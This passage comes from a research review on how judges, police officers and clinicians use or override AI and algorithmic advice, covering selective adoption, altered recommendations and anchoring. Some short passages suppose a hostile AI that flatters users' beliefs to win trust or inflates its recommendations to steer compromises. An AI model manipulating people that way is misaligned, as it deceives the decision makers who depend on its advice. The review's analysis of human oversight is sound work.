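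Officers trusted the recommendation more when it matched their professional judgment, by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, and those who trusted it more were more likely to follow it. But they still rated their trust in contrary recommendations at nearly 5 out of 7. The researchers could not say how much the AI changed where officers went. They had included a group that saw no recommendation, which could have served as a baseline, but dropped it from the analysis because it did not bear on their hypotheses.

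Explaining the recommendation had no statistically significant effect on trust. *Even explanations will not help in trusting this fundamentally biased system* (2025) reports a later experiment on predictive policing with retired police officers and lay people. In it, explanations combining text and images raised the officers' trust but did not improve their decisions.

Lay people can be much less attached to their own opinions. In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) had 81 people read descriptions of symptoms, choose one of three diagnoses and then listen to an AI that agreed or disagreed. They changed their diagnosis 45.7 per cent of the time when the AI disagreed and 1.2 per cent when it agreed. The researchers call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. But anyone who gives an advisor any weight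 will change their mind more often after disagreement, and these participants did so almost half the time.

Their confidence ratings are more suggestive, because they rose when the AI agreed and hardly moved when it disagreed. Even this is hard to interpret, since nearly half of the ratings after a disagreement were for a new diagnosis. A rise in confidence among those who switched could have hidden a fall among those who kept their answer.

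The clearest attempt to measure the effect in experts comes from pathology. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then again two weeks later with an AI's figure on the screen. The researchers worked out how much the AI's figure and the expert's first estimate each contributed to the final one, using only cases where the expert was wrong both times.

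When the AI's figure was within 15 percentage points of the expert's first estimate, its weight was 0.60 and the first estimate's was 0.25. When it was further away, the weights were 0.43 and 0.47. Experts were also more confident when the AI was close, at 3.9 out of 5 compared with 3.2. Rosbach and colleagues are particularly worried about "false confirmation", in which an expert and an AI make the same mistake and the expert is reassured by the agreement, which makes the mistake harder to catch.

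The difference in weights may partly reflect how the researchers chose the cases. They kept a close case only if the first estimate, the AI's figure and the final estimate were all wrong in the same direction, but did not apply this condition to the distant cases. Selecting cases partly by the expert's final estimate can exaggerate the AI's influence. A simpler measure, similar to the weight of advice, gave a smaller difference (0.55 against 0.49).

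Half of the images came with a ten-second timer, which raised the experts' average reliance on the AI from 0.49 to 0.55 and slightly weakened the link between how close its advice was to their own opinions and how closely they followed it. Rosbach and colleagues had expected hurried experts to rely more on their prior opinions, and so to be more selective. Being selective seems to take some time, because one has to compare the advice with one's own opinion.

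### How judges use risk scores

In many American courts, an algorithm scores how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again, and a judge decides whether to release them. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts, along with prosecutors, public defenders and pretrial officers, and observed 50 hours of hearings in one of the courts. These judges must get through heavy caseloads quickly, and by law they must protect the public while imposing the least restrictive conditions they can. They also face public criticism if a released defendant commits a crime. Esthappan found that when these pressures conflicted, judges "selectively invoked risk scores to legitimate punitive sanctions".

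If a judge cites a score to justify a decision already made, the score did not influence that decision, although having it as protection from blame might make the judge more willing to be harsh. Esthappan also describes earlier research in which judges disregarded scores because they saw them as a way of monitoring their discretion and devaluing their skills, and court officers adjusted the inputs until a score matched their own view. Interviews are a good way to learn about such motives, but court records are better for measuring how decisions turned out.

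Stevenson and Doleac studied sentencing in Virginia, which in the early 2000s introduced a risk score for people convicted of nonviolent felonies. Defendants who scored below a cutoff were recommended for diversion from jail or prison. The scores had some influence, as defendants just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. Still, judges diverted fewer than half of the defendants recommended for diversion.

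To find out why judges departed from the recommendations, Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants with the same score and the same sentence under the state's guidelines. Judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert defendants under 23 than older ones. That is a large difference, given that they diverted 44 per cent of defendants rated low-risk and 16 per cent of the rest. Judges also favoured women and unemployed people.

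The judges probably spared young defendants for some reason other than thinking the score overstated their risk. Young people do reoffend more, but courts have traditionally treated them as less culpable. Stevenson and Doleac also built their own risk score from court records and found no sign that judges departed from the official one to track risk better, though their score could not include what a judge noticed in the courtroom. In the published version of the paper, they conclude that the departures suggest "alternative objectives" (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024).

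Judges adopted the score selectively, using it when it suited their view of a just sentence. This also protected young defendants, whose chance of incarceration rose by 4 points relative to older defendants, compared with 15 points under full compliance in the researchers' simulation. But the same discretion disadvantaged Black defendants. In the highest risk category, judges were about 3 points less likely to divert them than white defendants with similar scores and recommended sentences, a disparity that is much harder to justify by culpability than leniency toward the young.

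### Whether overriding the algorithm improves decisions

Judges can have several legitimate aims in sentencing, so a departure from a risk score need not be a mistake. Bail is a stricter test where the law allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 62 bail judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city with such a law. The judges overrode the algorithm in 18 per cent of cases. They detained 12 per cent of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54 per cent of those it recommended detaining.

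A strict judge will see less misconduct than a lenient one by releasing fewer people, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 14 of them commit misconduct. If only 12 of the 80 defendants the algorithm rated safest would have done so, the judge's disagreements with the algorithm's ranking led to two extra cases. A stricter judge who released only the 70 defendants the algorithm rated safest would match the algorithm's results at that release rate.

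Nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues addressed this problem by using the nearly random assignment of cases to judges. Some judges released almost everyone with scores below a given level, and their cases show how such defendants behave when nearly all of them are free. The researchers used differences between judges to estimate how much misconduct there would be if all such defendants were released.

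They found that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70 per cent would have done better by choosing at random. On average, overriding raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm. These judges overrode it about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a court couldn't find them by counting overrides. The estimates for individual judges are also too imprecise to say with confidence which judges belong to the 10 per cent.

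The better judges seem to have used their expertise to correct the algorithm. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and whether a defendant could afford bail, none of which the algorithm used. The weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, although such a case has almost no bearing on the next defendant's risk.

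These results rule out successful correction of the algorithm's mistakes as the explanation for most judges' overrides, but they don't show that judges followed the advice only when it suited them. A judge can overreact to a recent case, or give too much weight to an out-of-state address, without wanting a particular result. Mercy towards young defendants could also have played some part, and Stevenson and Doleac expect it to affect bail as well as sentencing. However, Angelova and colleagues found much the same pattern when they analysed defendants separately by age, race and the seriousness of the charge.

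### When disagreement is a reason to trust an advisor less

People who favour advice that agrees with them are not necessarily biased. If they don't know how reliable an advisor is, they may have good reason to think less of it when it disagrees with them, like the doctor whose diagnosis an AI contradicted. By the same logic, agreement is evidence that the advisor is reliable.

A police officer might be 80 per cent sure that some robbers have fled by motorway. The officer thinks the AI is equally likely to be a good system, which is right 90 per cent of the time, or one that guesses between two routes. If the AI recommends the motorway, the chance that it is a good system rises from 50 to 60 per cent. If it recommends the other route, the chance falls to 34 per cent. The officer's confidence in the motorway becomes 90 per cent in the first case and 63 per cent in the second, so waiting by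 the motorway is the right choice either way.

An unbiased officer would therefore trust the AI more when it agreed and go to the expected place whatever it recommended. Selten and colleagues attributed this pattern to confirmation bias. Their results are compatible with bias but don't show that the officers acted unreasonably.

The reply works only if the original belief is well founded. A surname is no evidence of how well someone teaches, and participants in the school-board experiments had much better evidence in the written evaluations. Someone who believes the stereotype can still reason as the police officer does, and will then judge an advisor more reliable if its advice matches the stereotype. The reply explains why such a prejudice goes uncorrected, but it doesn't justify the prejudice.

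Even a well-founded belief can lead people to trust an AI just because it agrees with them. If an AI repeated the officer's opinion on three occasions, and the officer took each agreement as independent evidence, the officer's estimate of the chance that it was a good system would rise from 50 to 76 per cent, even if the AI had no information about robbers. A hostile advisor could therefore earn trust by guessing what people already thought, without first giving accurate advice.

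The reply also requires people to do things that a merely selective person wouldn't. They have to become less sure of their own view after a disagreement, as the officer does when their confidence falls from 80 per cent to 63. If the disagreement makes them think the AI is probably guessing, they should give less weight to its next recommendation, even a welcome one. Once they know how accurate the AI is in cases like theirs, disagreement is no longer evidence about its quality. An officer who knew that the AI was right nine times in ten should take the other route, as it recommends, because their confidence in the motorway would fall to 31 per cent.

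An experiment could use these differences to distinguish reasonable doubt from selective adoption. It would need to record what people believed, and how strongly, before they saw any advice, and then randomly assign them equally accurate advice that either agreed or disagreed with those beliefs.

| What the researchers do | If people reasonably doubt the advisor | If people take what suits them |
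|---|---|---|
| Show some participants a verified record on similar cases | They follow unwelcome advice as often as the record justifies | They still resist unwelcome advice |
| Follow a disagreement with a welcome recommendation | They give it less weight than before | They give it as much weight as ever |
| Pay some participants a bonus if one answer turns out to be true | The bonus makes no difference to which advice they follow | They follow advice that favours the bonus |
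| Change an irrelevant detail, such as a name | They follow the advice equally often | They follow it more often for one name |

The last test needs care, because someone who sincerely believes a stereotype will consider the name relevant. Asking people for their own estimates before they see any advice would reveal such beliefs, and comparing those estimates with outcomes would show whether the beliefs were well founded.

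Existing court records can't settle the question, because the judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied received the algorithm's recommendation in the same report as the facts of the case, so nobody knows what they would have decided from the facts alone. In a random sample of cases, a court could have judges record a provisional decision before seeing the recommendation, then compare the accuracy of their final decisions with the algorithm's at equal release rates. If judges mostly disregarded recommendations that contradicted their provisional decisions, and their final decisions were no more accurate than the algorithm's, it would be hard to attribute their overrides to expertise.

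## Altering a recommendation instead of accepting or rejecting it

A decision maker can also reshape a recommendation by changing its content or the reasons given for it. A doctor who gives half the dose an AI proposed changes the content, as does a committee that closes only four of the 12 routes an AI recommended closing. If the committee closed all 12 but cited a shortage of drivers instead of the AI's reason, low passenger numbers, it would change only the reasons.

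A study that records each recommendation as "accepted" or "overridden" misses both kinds of change. The half dose doesn't match the advice, so it counts as an override, as if the AI had made no difference. The 12 closures count as an acceptance, even though the official case for closing the routes no longer rested on the passenger figures, so disproving those figures would not undermine it.

### How clinicians negotiate with an AI

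Some of the most detailed evidence on altered recommendations comes from the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors raise a patient's blood pressure with fluids and drugs called vasopressors. Too much of either can do harm, and experts often disagree about the right amounts, so doctors have plenty of room to compromise between a recommended dose and their own judgment.

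In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while choosing treatments for four patients taken from hospital records. The clinicians chose without AI for the first patient and with recommendations from a model trained on past cases for the other three. The researchers deliberately picked situations in which the model's recommendations differed from usual practice. They then sorted the clinicians into four groups, based mainly on the clinicians' comments.

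| Group | Clinicians | How they used the recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Relied on their own assessment every time |
| Negotiate | 12 | Followed some parts and changed, delayed or rejected others |
| Consider | 3 | Took or rejected each recommendation as a whole |
| Rely | 2 | Accepted at least part of every recommendation |

The AI had no apparent influence on 18 of the negotiators' 36 decisions. In the rest, they might give the recommended fluids but not the vasopressor, or change a dose. One planned to start with fluids and add the vasopressor a couple of hours later if the patient didn't respond. Negotiators rated the AI as more useful than the other clinicians did, with an average of 4.6 out of 7 compared with 2.8.

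Some alterations only corrected for quirks in the model. It worked with a fixed set of doses, one of which was 75 millilitres of fluid over four hours. A clinician compared giving so little to "sprinkling water on her".

The study's answer form alone would have missed much of this, because clinicians could only choose to start or increase each treatment, stop or reduce it, or leave it unchanged. Most changes to doses and timing came out only in what they said. Their choices on the form fully matched the AI's about 42 per cent of the time when they saw its recommendation and 33 per cent when they didn't. The share of choices that matched what most senior physicians had chosen without the AI fell from 63 to 50 per cent when clinicians saw its advice. Of the 36 AI-assisted decisions that departed from that majority choice, only six fully matched the AI. The advice may have moved clinicians away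 from the usual treatment without moving them all the way to the AI's recommendation, although the study was too small to establish this.

The AI may have influenced even the clinicians in the "ignore" group. Several kept their original decision but said the AI had made them less sure of it. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should study not only whether a person follows AI advice but also how each piece of AI information affects their reasoning, for example by prompting them to consider an alternative.

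### Testing altered advice with 228 physicians

The think-aloud study could not show whether altering advice leads to better decisions. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, using an AI that finds the 100 past patients most similar to the current one and recommends whichever treatment had the lowest death rate among them. When the researchers checked the AI against the records of 6,928 patients, its recommendations looked better overall than the doctors' decisions. This advantage disappeared in complex cases, such as patients with abnormal results in many organ systems.

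They then tested 228 critical care physicians in the United States on six complex cases, each with 14 to 16 possible treatments. A panel of five sepsis experts, who had not seen the AI's advice, had already rated every treatment, and the highest-rated treatments in each case counted as optimal. Each physician decided four to six cases and saw AI advice on all but one, chosen at random. The cases without advice served as the baseline.

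The researchers randomly assigned each physician to receive a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. They also estimated how often physicians would have chosen an optimal treatment if they had always followed the advice.

| Advice | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if always followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
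| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation chose an optimal treatment 56.3 per cent of the time, compared with 47.1 per cent for physicians without advice. Those who saw the recommendation did far better than the recommendation itself, but physicians without advice also beat it. The benefit of the advice is therefore the 9-point difference between the two groups, which could be due to chance (p = 0.077). In the main analysis, none of the three formats differed significantly from having no advice. A secondary analysis, which also counted nearly optimal treatments as good and adjusted for the quality of the advice, did find that a single recommendation helped (p = 0.008), so the benefit may be real, but this experiment doesn't establish it.

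A single recommendation led to significantly better decisions than a list of options to avoid (p = 0.002). The researchers had expected less prescriptive advice to protect physicians from the AI's mistakes by leaving more to their own judgment. Seven physicians wrote in comments that the AI had made them think harder about the patient or reassess the case, and five of those had seen a single recommendation. One felt as though "someone else was watching over me judging my decision". Some who saw several options were confused when the options conflicted. A definite plan may be easier to question than a list, though seven comments are weak evidence for this.

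### Moving one step away from poor advice

To find out how physicians had used the advice, Sivaraman and colleagues arranged the treatments on a grid, with fluids along one side and vasopressors along the other. They classified each physician's choice as mentioned by the AI, adjacent to a mentioned plan, or other. An adjacent plan matches the AI's on one treatment and is one step away on the other. If the AI recommends up to a litre of fluid with one vasopressor, more than a litre with one vasopressor is adjacent. Removing fluid with diuretics and giving no vasopressor counts as other.

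Among physicians who saw a single recommendation, 26.8 per cent of choices matched it exactly, compared with 8.0 per cent of unaided choices. The increase was not significantly smaller for poor recommendations, so some physicians followed bad advice.

When the recommendation was good, the share of choices that were adjacent plans fell from 48.7 per cent without advice to 21.3 per cent with it, probably because physicians who would have chosen an adjacent plan moved to the recommended one. When the recommendation was poor, the share rose from 25.5 to 38.8 per cent. The researchers call this "advice adaptation". They think that disagreeing with the recommendation led physicians to reconsider the case and then move part of the way towards the recommended plan.

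Physicians tended to keep the AI's plan for fluids and change its plan for vasopressors. In one case, the AI's advice made physicians 24 percentage points more likely to choose to give fluid first and add a vasopressor only if the fluid didn't work. The AI couldn't have recommended this plan, because its model didn't include conditional plans.

The evidence for adaptation is weaker than it first appears. The rise in adjacent choices after poor advice could be due to chance (p = 0.09). The difference in adjacent choices between good and poor advice is clearly significant, but about two thirds of it comes from the fall when the advice was good. The researchers added this analysis after collecting the data, to explain their main result, so it needs testing in a new experiment.

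When the AI's recommendation was poor, plans adjacent to it were much more likely to be optimal than plans further away. The expert panel had rated every treatment beforehand, so this mostly reflects the fact that the best treatment in these cases was usually one step from the poor recommendation. It doesn't show that the physicians were especially good at repairing bad advice. Small errors are easy to repair, but an AI that made larger ones would give people a less useful starting point, and a hostile AI could avoid recommending anything close to the best treatment.

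The other two formats led to less useful changes. When the AI listed poor plans as options to consider, physicians chose them 17.8 per cent of the time, up from 1.8 per cent without advice. When it wrongly listed good treatments as options to avoid, physicians chose them 4.1 per cent of the time, down from 15.5 per cent. A mistaken warning can therefore steer people away from the right choice, although those who distrust an AI might think it safer to let it rule options out than to let it recommend one.

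### When a compromise with bad advice helps

Adapting a recommendation might let decision makers get something useful from weak advice, or it might lead them to adopt a milder version of a bad proposal, depending on what the best decision was. Suppose the transport committee would have closed no routes without the AI's plan for 12 closures, but closed four after seeing it. If the right number was five, even a bad plan improved the decision. If the right number was zero, the committee made four unnecessary closures despite rejecting the plan. If the right number was two, closing four routes was as far from it as closing none.

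In general, moving a numerical decision towards advice brings it closer to the best one only if the best one lies in the same direction and the move is less than twice the distance to it. The amount by which decision makers reduce a recommendation doesn't show whether these conditions are met. When a committee cuts an AI's proposal from 12 closures to four, the reduction doesn't show whether the remaining four are justified, though the committee may feel that it has dealt with the problem.

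In the sepsis experiment, physicians who moved one step from a poor recommendation often reached an optimal treatment, while others adopted the poor recommendation unchanged. Overall, those who saw a single recommendation did at least as well as unaided physicians, so there is no sign that the bad advice did net harm. But they were experts with detailed notes on each patient, so they could judge a proposal on its merits. A committee that got both the proposal and the supporting figures from the same AI would be less able to do so.

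Nobody had told these physicians to distrust the system either. The screen described the recommended treatment as the one with the lowest risk of death among similar patients, and the participants had volunteered for a study involving AI. Physicians who thought the system was incompetent might have ignored it more often, which would have prevented some harmful choices but also some useful reconsideration. If they had thought it was hostile, any compromise would have been risky, because a system that predicts compromise can exaggerate its recommendation to get the result it is aiming for.

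### Rejecting a dose as unsafe but still moving towards it

People can reject a recommendation as dangerous and still change their own decision after seeing it. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) studied 38 physicians in a simulated hospital ward, with a mannequin as the patient and a researcher playing the nurse. For each of six patients, the physicians prescribed doses of fluid and vasopressor, saw what they believed was an AI's recommendation and prescribed again. The researchers had written the recommendations and made two of the six unsafe, with extremely high or low doses.

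The physicians also said whether they would stop the recommended doses if a machine were about to give them automatically. They would have stopped 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 per cent of the safe ones. They would have either stopped or asked a senior colleague about 92 per cent of the unsafe recommendations. For one of the two unsafe recommendations, the nurse tried three times to change each physician's mind. Of the 38 physicians who had meant to stop it or let it through, the nurse persuaded only two to let it go ahead.

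Yet physicians did not give significantly different weight to safe and unsafe recommendations when they wrote their own prescriptions. The same weight produces a larger change when the advice is further from the dose a physician first had in mind. Vasopressor doses moved by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice. Fluid doses, however, moved less after unsafe advice (40 millilitres per hour, compared with 80). A hospital that recorded only whether its doctors would stop a dangerous recommendation would miss these changes.

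The study had no comparison group that prescribed twice without advice, so the physicians might have made some of the changes anyway on second thought. A study of this size could also have missed a real difference in the weight given to advice. The physicians who changed their doses most after unsafe advice tended to ask for senior help, so on a real ward a colleague might have caught the mistake.

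Half of the physicians also provided usable eye-tracking data, which Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) analysed in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*. Their eyes came to rest on the AI's screen an average of 962 times when its advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all the extra attention went to the recommendation. The physicians did not look significantly more at the AI's explanations, and Festor and colleagues found that they did not look back more at the patient's chart or monitor. They evidently noticed that something was wrong but showed little sign of rechecking the evidence to identify the problem.

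In the eye-tracking study, physicians' ratings of how useful they had found each explanation were unrelated to how much they had looked at it. People's accounts of what helped them may therefore be a poor guide to what they used, although this doesn't show that they replaced the AI's reasons with their own. Researchers could test this by randomly varying the reason an AI gives for the same recommendation and asking people to justify their decisions. If the AI's reason changed what people decided but did not appear in their justifications, they would have followed its reasoning while attributing the decision to something else.

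### How permission to alter advice makes people accept it

People are more willing to use an algorithm if they can alter its answers. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey report three studies in which participants earned money for accurate forecasts and could use either their own forecasts or an algorithm's. Participants knew the algorithm was imperfect, but were considerably more likely to choose it when they could modify its forecasts, even if only slightly. They also forecast more accurately as a result.

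Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, found the same effect among 280 people who predicted how many bicycles a rental scheme would hire out in a given hour. Participants learned that a model's predictions were off by 80 bicycles on average. Some could then either use its predictions unchanged or do without them, while others could adjust each prediction by up to 50. Those who could adjust them were significantly more likely to choose the model. Showing people how the model worked had no significant effect, which suggests that they cared more about having some control over the predictions than about understanding the model.

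A third group could change the predictions as much as they liked. In the whole experiment, 68 people predicted more accurately than the model. All but one of them had seen its predictions, and these 67 were more than a third of the people who could make adjustments. Some probably had useful knowledge to add, but others may have been lucky, since small random changes to 20 predictions will sometimes improve them.

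Letting people choose a forecasting model and its settings can make them more satisfied and less inclined to adjust its forecasts afterwards, according to research cited in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024).

Letting people alter advice within limits can therefore increase its influence. Suppose someone expects 300 rentals and the model would predict 150. If they refuse to use the model, they submit 300 and it has no influence. If they accept it because they can adjust its prediction by up to 50, the highest number they can submit is 200, two thirds of the way from their estimate to the model's. This is an improvement when the model is more accurate than its users, as it usually was in the bicycle experiment. If the model were biased, the same right to adjust could lead people who would otherwise have refused its predictions to submit numbers within 50 of them.

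## Whether advice judged worthless still pulls estimates toward it

People who discount an AI's advice, pick from it or alter it still use part of it on purpose. A number they consider worthless may also influence them unintentionally. This effect is called anchoring, and it occurs when a number or proposal shifts a later judgment more than any information it carries would justify. If anchoring is strong, the transport committee could dismiss the plan for 12 closures as nonsense, sincerely try to ignore it, and still close more routes than if it had never seen the plan.

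### Telling anchoring from learning

It is reasonable to move towards advice that deserves some weight. If an advisor deserves a weight of 0.2 and gets 0.3, only the extra 0.1 can be anchoring, and researchers seldom know the deserved weight that precisely. They can avoid this problem by using numbers that people know to be useless. These deserve no weight, so any movement towards them is a bias.

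Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, recounts the classic demonstration, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1974. They rigged a wheel numbered from 0 to 100 so that it stopped at either 10 or 65. People who had watched it spin said whether the percentage of African countries belonging to the United Nations was above or below that number, and then estimated the percentage. Those who saw 10 estimated 25 per cent, and those who saw 65 estimated 45 per cent. The anchoring index expresses the size of the effect:

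anchoring index = (estimate after high anchor − estimate after low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

The anchoring index here is (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10) = 20 ÷ 55, or about 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchor made no difference, and an index of 1 means estimates rose point for point with the anchor.

The index is closely related to the weight of advice, but calculating it doesn't require anyone to give a first estimate. Let m be the average estimate people would have given without the wheel, and w the share of the distance they move towards its number. Those who saw 65 average 65w + (1 − w)m, and those who saw 10 average 10w + (1 − w)m. Subtracting the second average from the first removes m and leaves 55w. The index divides this by 55, the difference between the wheel's two numbers, so it equals w.

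Because m drops out, the index can't show which number moved people's estimates. If people who never saw the wheel would have said 25 per cent, the 10 had no effect and the 65 accounted for the whole difference. Checking this requires a third group that sees no number. A high index also doesn't prove bias, since two groups given different forecasts by an excellent forecaster would end up far apart too, and would be right to. The wheel is a good test only because its number obviously carries no information about the United Nations.

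### Advice that people were told was useless

In a judge-advisor experiment, Schultze's *Die Übernutzung nicht valider Ratschläge* (2010; roughly, "The overuse of invalid advice") told some participants that their advice consisted of random numbers from a computer and had no validity. They still did not disregard it completely. This was partly because they misjudged the numbers' validity, which is closer to a mistaken belief than to anchoring. The rest of the effect arose because they considered whether the number might be right and, in doing so, recalled things they knew that fitted it.

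In 2017 Schultze and two colleagues published four further experiments on the same question. Judges again moved systematically towards advice that the researchers had introduced as useless, and this effect remained after the researchers controlled for deliberate use of the advice. Intentions are hard to measure, so the controls may have missed some deliberate use. But the researchers also found that the anchoring part of the movement did not depend on the quality of the advice.

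If that is right, distrust can remove only part of an advisor's influence. Suppose people mean to give a good advisor a weight of 0.3 and a worthless one a weight of 0, and anchoring adds 0.1 to both. The good advisor then gets 0.4, which may still be less than the quality of its advice justifies, and the worthless one gets 0.1, which is too much. The same person can therefore underuse good advice and overuse bad advice without responding inconsistently to either.

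A much larger body of research found a far stronger pull towards advice from seemingly poor advisors, but that advice may still have been worth using. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. Participants moved 48 per cent of the way towards the advice when descriptions of the advisor suggested high quality, and 32 per cent when they suggested low quality. If an advisor's typical error is one and a half times the judge's own and their errors are independent, the advice should get a weight of 1 ÷ (1 + 2.25), or about 0.31, so the 32 per cent could be entirely reasonable. The comparison does show that advisors with unflattering descriptions lose only about a third of the weight given to those with flattering ones.

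### Random numbers and forbidden evidence in court

In the best-known test on professionals, *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), Englich, Mussweiler and Strack asked German legal professionals to sentence a shoplifter. In one experiment, participants determined the prosecutor's demand by throwing a pair of dice, which the researchers had loaded to total 3 or 9. Those who threw a 3 gave an average sentence of about five months and those who threw a 9 about eight, so the index was (8 − 5) ÷ (9 − 3) = 0.5. In the other experiments, demands from an irrelevant source and demands that participants knew to be random had similar effects. Professional experience did not reduce the influence of these demands.

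The researchers also found that a high demand made incriminating arguments come to mind more easily. So if an AI's figure has already led someone to think of reasons for a severe decision, discarding the figure will not cancel its influence, because those reasons will remain and will seem to be the person's own.

People often cite the dice experiment, but nobody seems to have published a direct replication of it. Two of its authors also claimed that numbers flashed too briefly to notice can act as anchors. FORRT's *Subliminal anchoring*, an entry in a database of replications, records a failed attempt to reproduce that effect. The failure isn't direct evidence against the dice result, because the lawyers could see their dice. Anchoring on visible numbers is much better supported, at least for questions of fact. When researchers repeated classic anchoring questions in 36 samples, they found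 stronger effects than the original study had.

*Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) combined 29 studies of legal decisions with 8,549 participants. In the studies that included a group without an anchor, the anchor shifted decisions by an average of 0.58 standard deviations, a moderate effect. Some studies with weak results appeared to have gone unpublished, so the true figure may be lower. The anchors also vary in how much relevant information they contain. A plaintiff who demands more money may have suffered more, so a judge who awards more in response could be using that information.

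One of the cleaner cases used a number that said almost nothing about the damage. *The Impact of Cognitive Biases on Professionals' Decision-Making*, a review of four occupations, describes an experiment in which judges decided how much to award the victim of a serious injury. Half of them first ruled on a motion to dismiss the case because it fell short of the $75,000 minimum for a federal court. These judges awarded an average of $882,000, and the others $1,249,000. The second group supplies an unaided baseline, so the share of the distance covered is

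(1,249,000 − 882,000) ÷ (1,249,000 − 75,000) = 0.31.

Bystranowski's team call the motion meritless because the injuries were plainly worth more than $75,000. The judges had good reason to reject that figure, yet it appears to have cut the victim's award by $367,000.

Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005), in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, tested judges on a different task, ignoring information that the law forbids them to use. The judges had difficulty disregarding

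- a demand disclosed in settlement talks,
- a conversation protected by attorney-client privilege,
- the sexual history of an alleged rape victim,
- a plaintiff's criminal convictions, and
- information that the government had promised not to rely on at sentencing.

This information affected their decisions even when the researchers reminded them that it was inadmissible, or when the judges had ruled it inadmissible themselves.

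The judges did manage to ignore information that the police had obtained by violating a defendant's right to counsel. They also ignored what a search had turned up when deciding whether the police had had probable cause to carry it out. The legal question may have helped in the search case, because it concerns what the police knew beforehand and so gives a judge something definite to think about other than what the search found.

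Most of this is not anchoring, because only some of the information was numerical and nearly all of it was relevant, which is why the law has to forbid its use. A judge who learns of a plaintiff's convictions has relevant information, and it is hard to reason as though they did not. Still, these experiments are closer to the transport committee's position than the dice are. An AI's plan may also contain real information, which the members have to set aside because they themselves voted to.

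### Whether AI advice works as an anchor

Several researchers have described AI advice as an anchor, but an experiment in which people follow an AI's errors does not necessarily show that they are biased.

The most direct attempt used COMPAS, a program that many American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Online workers read descriptions of 40 real defendants and rated each one's risk. The researchers lowered every COMPAS score by three points for some workers and raised it by three for others, keeping all the scores between 0 and 10. The average rating was 3.88 in the first group and 5.96 in the second. No defendant's two scores were more than six points apart, so the 2.08-point difference in ratings implies an index of at least 0.35. The researchers put it at 0.57.

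The workers had no way of knowing that the scores had been altered. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, the real COMPAS predictions were right 65 per cent of the time, while workers who saw no scores were right 54 per cent of the time, so workers unaware of the change ought to move towards the scores. The result shows that errors in the software will pass into human ratings, which is a serious problem for courts that rely on human review to catch them. But it doesn't show that the workers would have followed a score they considered worthless.

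That earlier experiment came closer to testing distrust. Some workers saw a warning, based on wording the Wisconsin Supreme Court had recommended, that studies had questioned the program's treatment of minorities. Their accuracy was 53.5 per cent, compared with 51.0 per cent for those who saw the scores without the warning, a difference small enough to be chance. But people can change many answers without changing their overall accuracy, so accuracy is a poor measure of whether the warning weakened the scores' influence.

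*Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) reports a similar difficulty with a different task. Participants predicted whether students would pass a class, with help from an AI. They believed the AI was 85 per cent accurate because the researchers had chosen practice questions on which it was. In the test, the researchers reversed eight of the AI's 36 predictions, which cut its accuracy to 58 per cent. Participants with 25 seconds to answer were less likely to follow the reversed predictions than those with 10, which the researchers took as evidence that time helps people move away from an anchor.

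Collins objects that these people had good reason to defer to the AI, because the experimenters had misled them about it. In a second experiment, people with AI help did worse than people working alone when the AI was wrong, but better when it was right. To avoid its errors, the assisted participants would have had to ignore an advisor they had seen succeed. Collins also points out that most research finds the opposite problem, with people straying too far from the advice of an AI that is better than they are. His objection is sound for advisors that people trust, but it doesn't settle what happens with advisors they distrust.

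Evidence from specialists has the same limitation. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) looked for anchoring among pathology experts. As in the team's 2024 study, the experts estimated tumour-cell percentages alone, then again two weeks later with an AI's figure. The AI's figure influenced the final estimate nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate did, and time pressure again increased the AI's influence. In about 7 per cent of the assisted assessments, an expert whose first estimate was on the correct side of a clinically important threshold followed the AI to the wrong side. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

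A weight of about one half may be reasonable. Rosbach and colleagues note that it would generally be a rational response to well-intentioned, independent advice, and the AI made the experts more accurate overall. Some experts may have simply averaged their own estimates with the AI's, the strategy named in the title of *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*.

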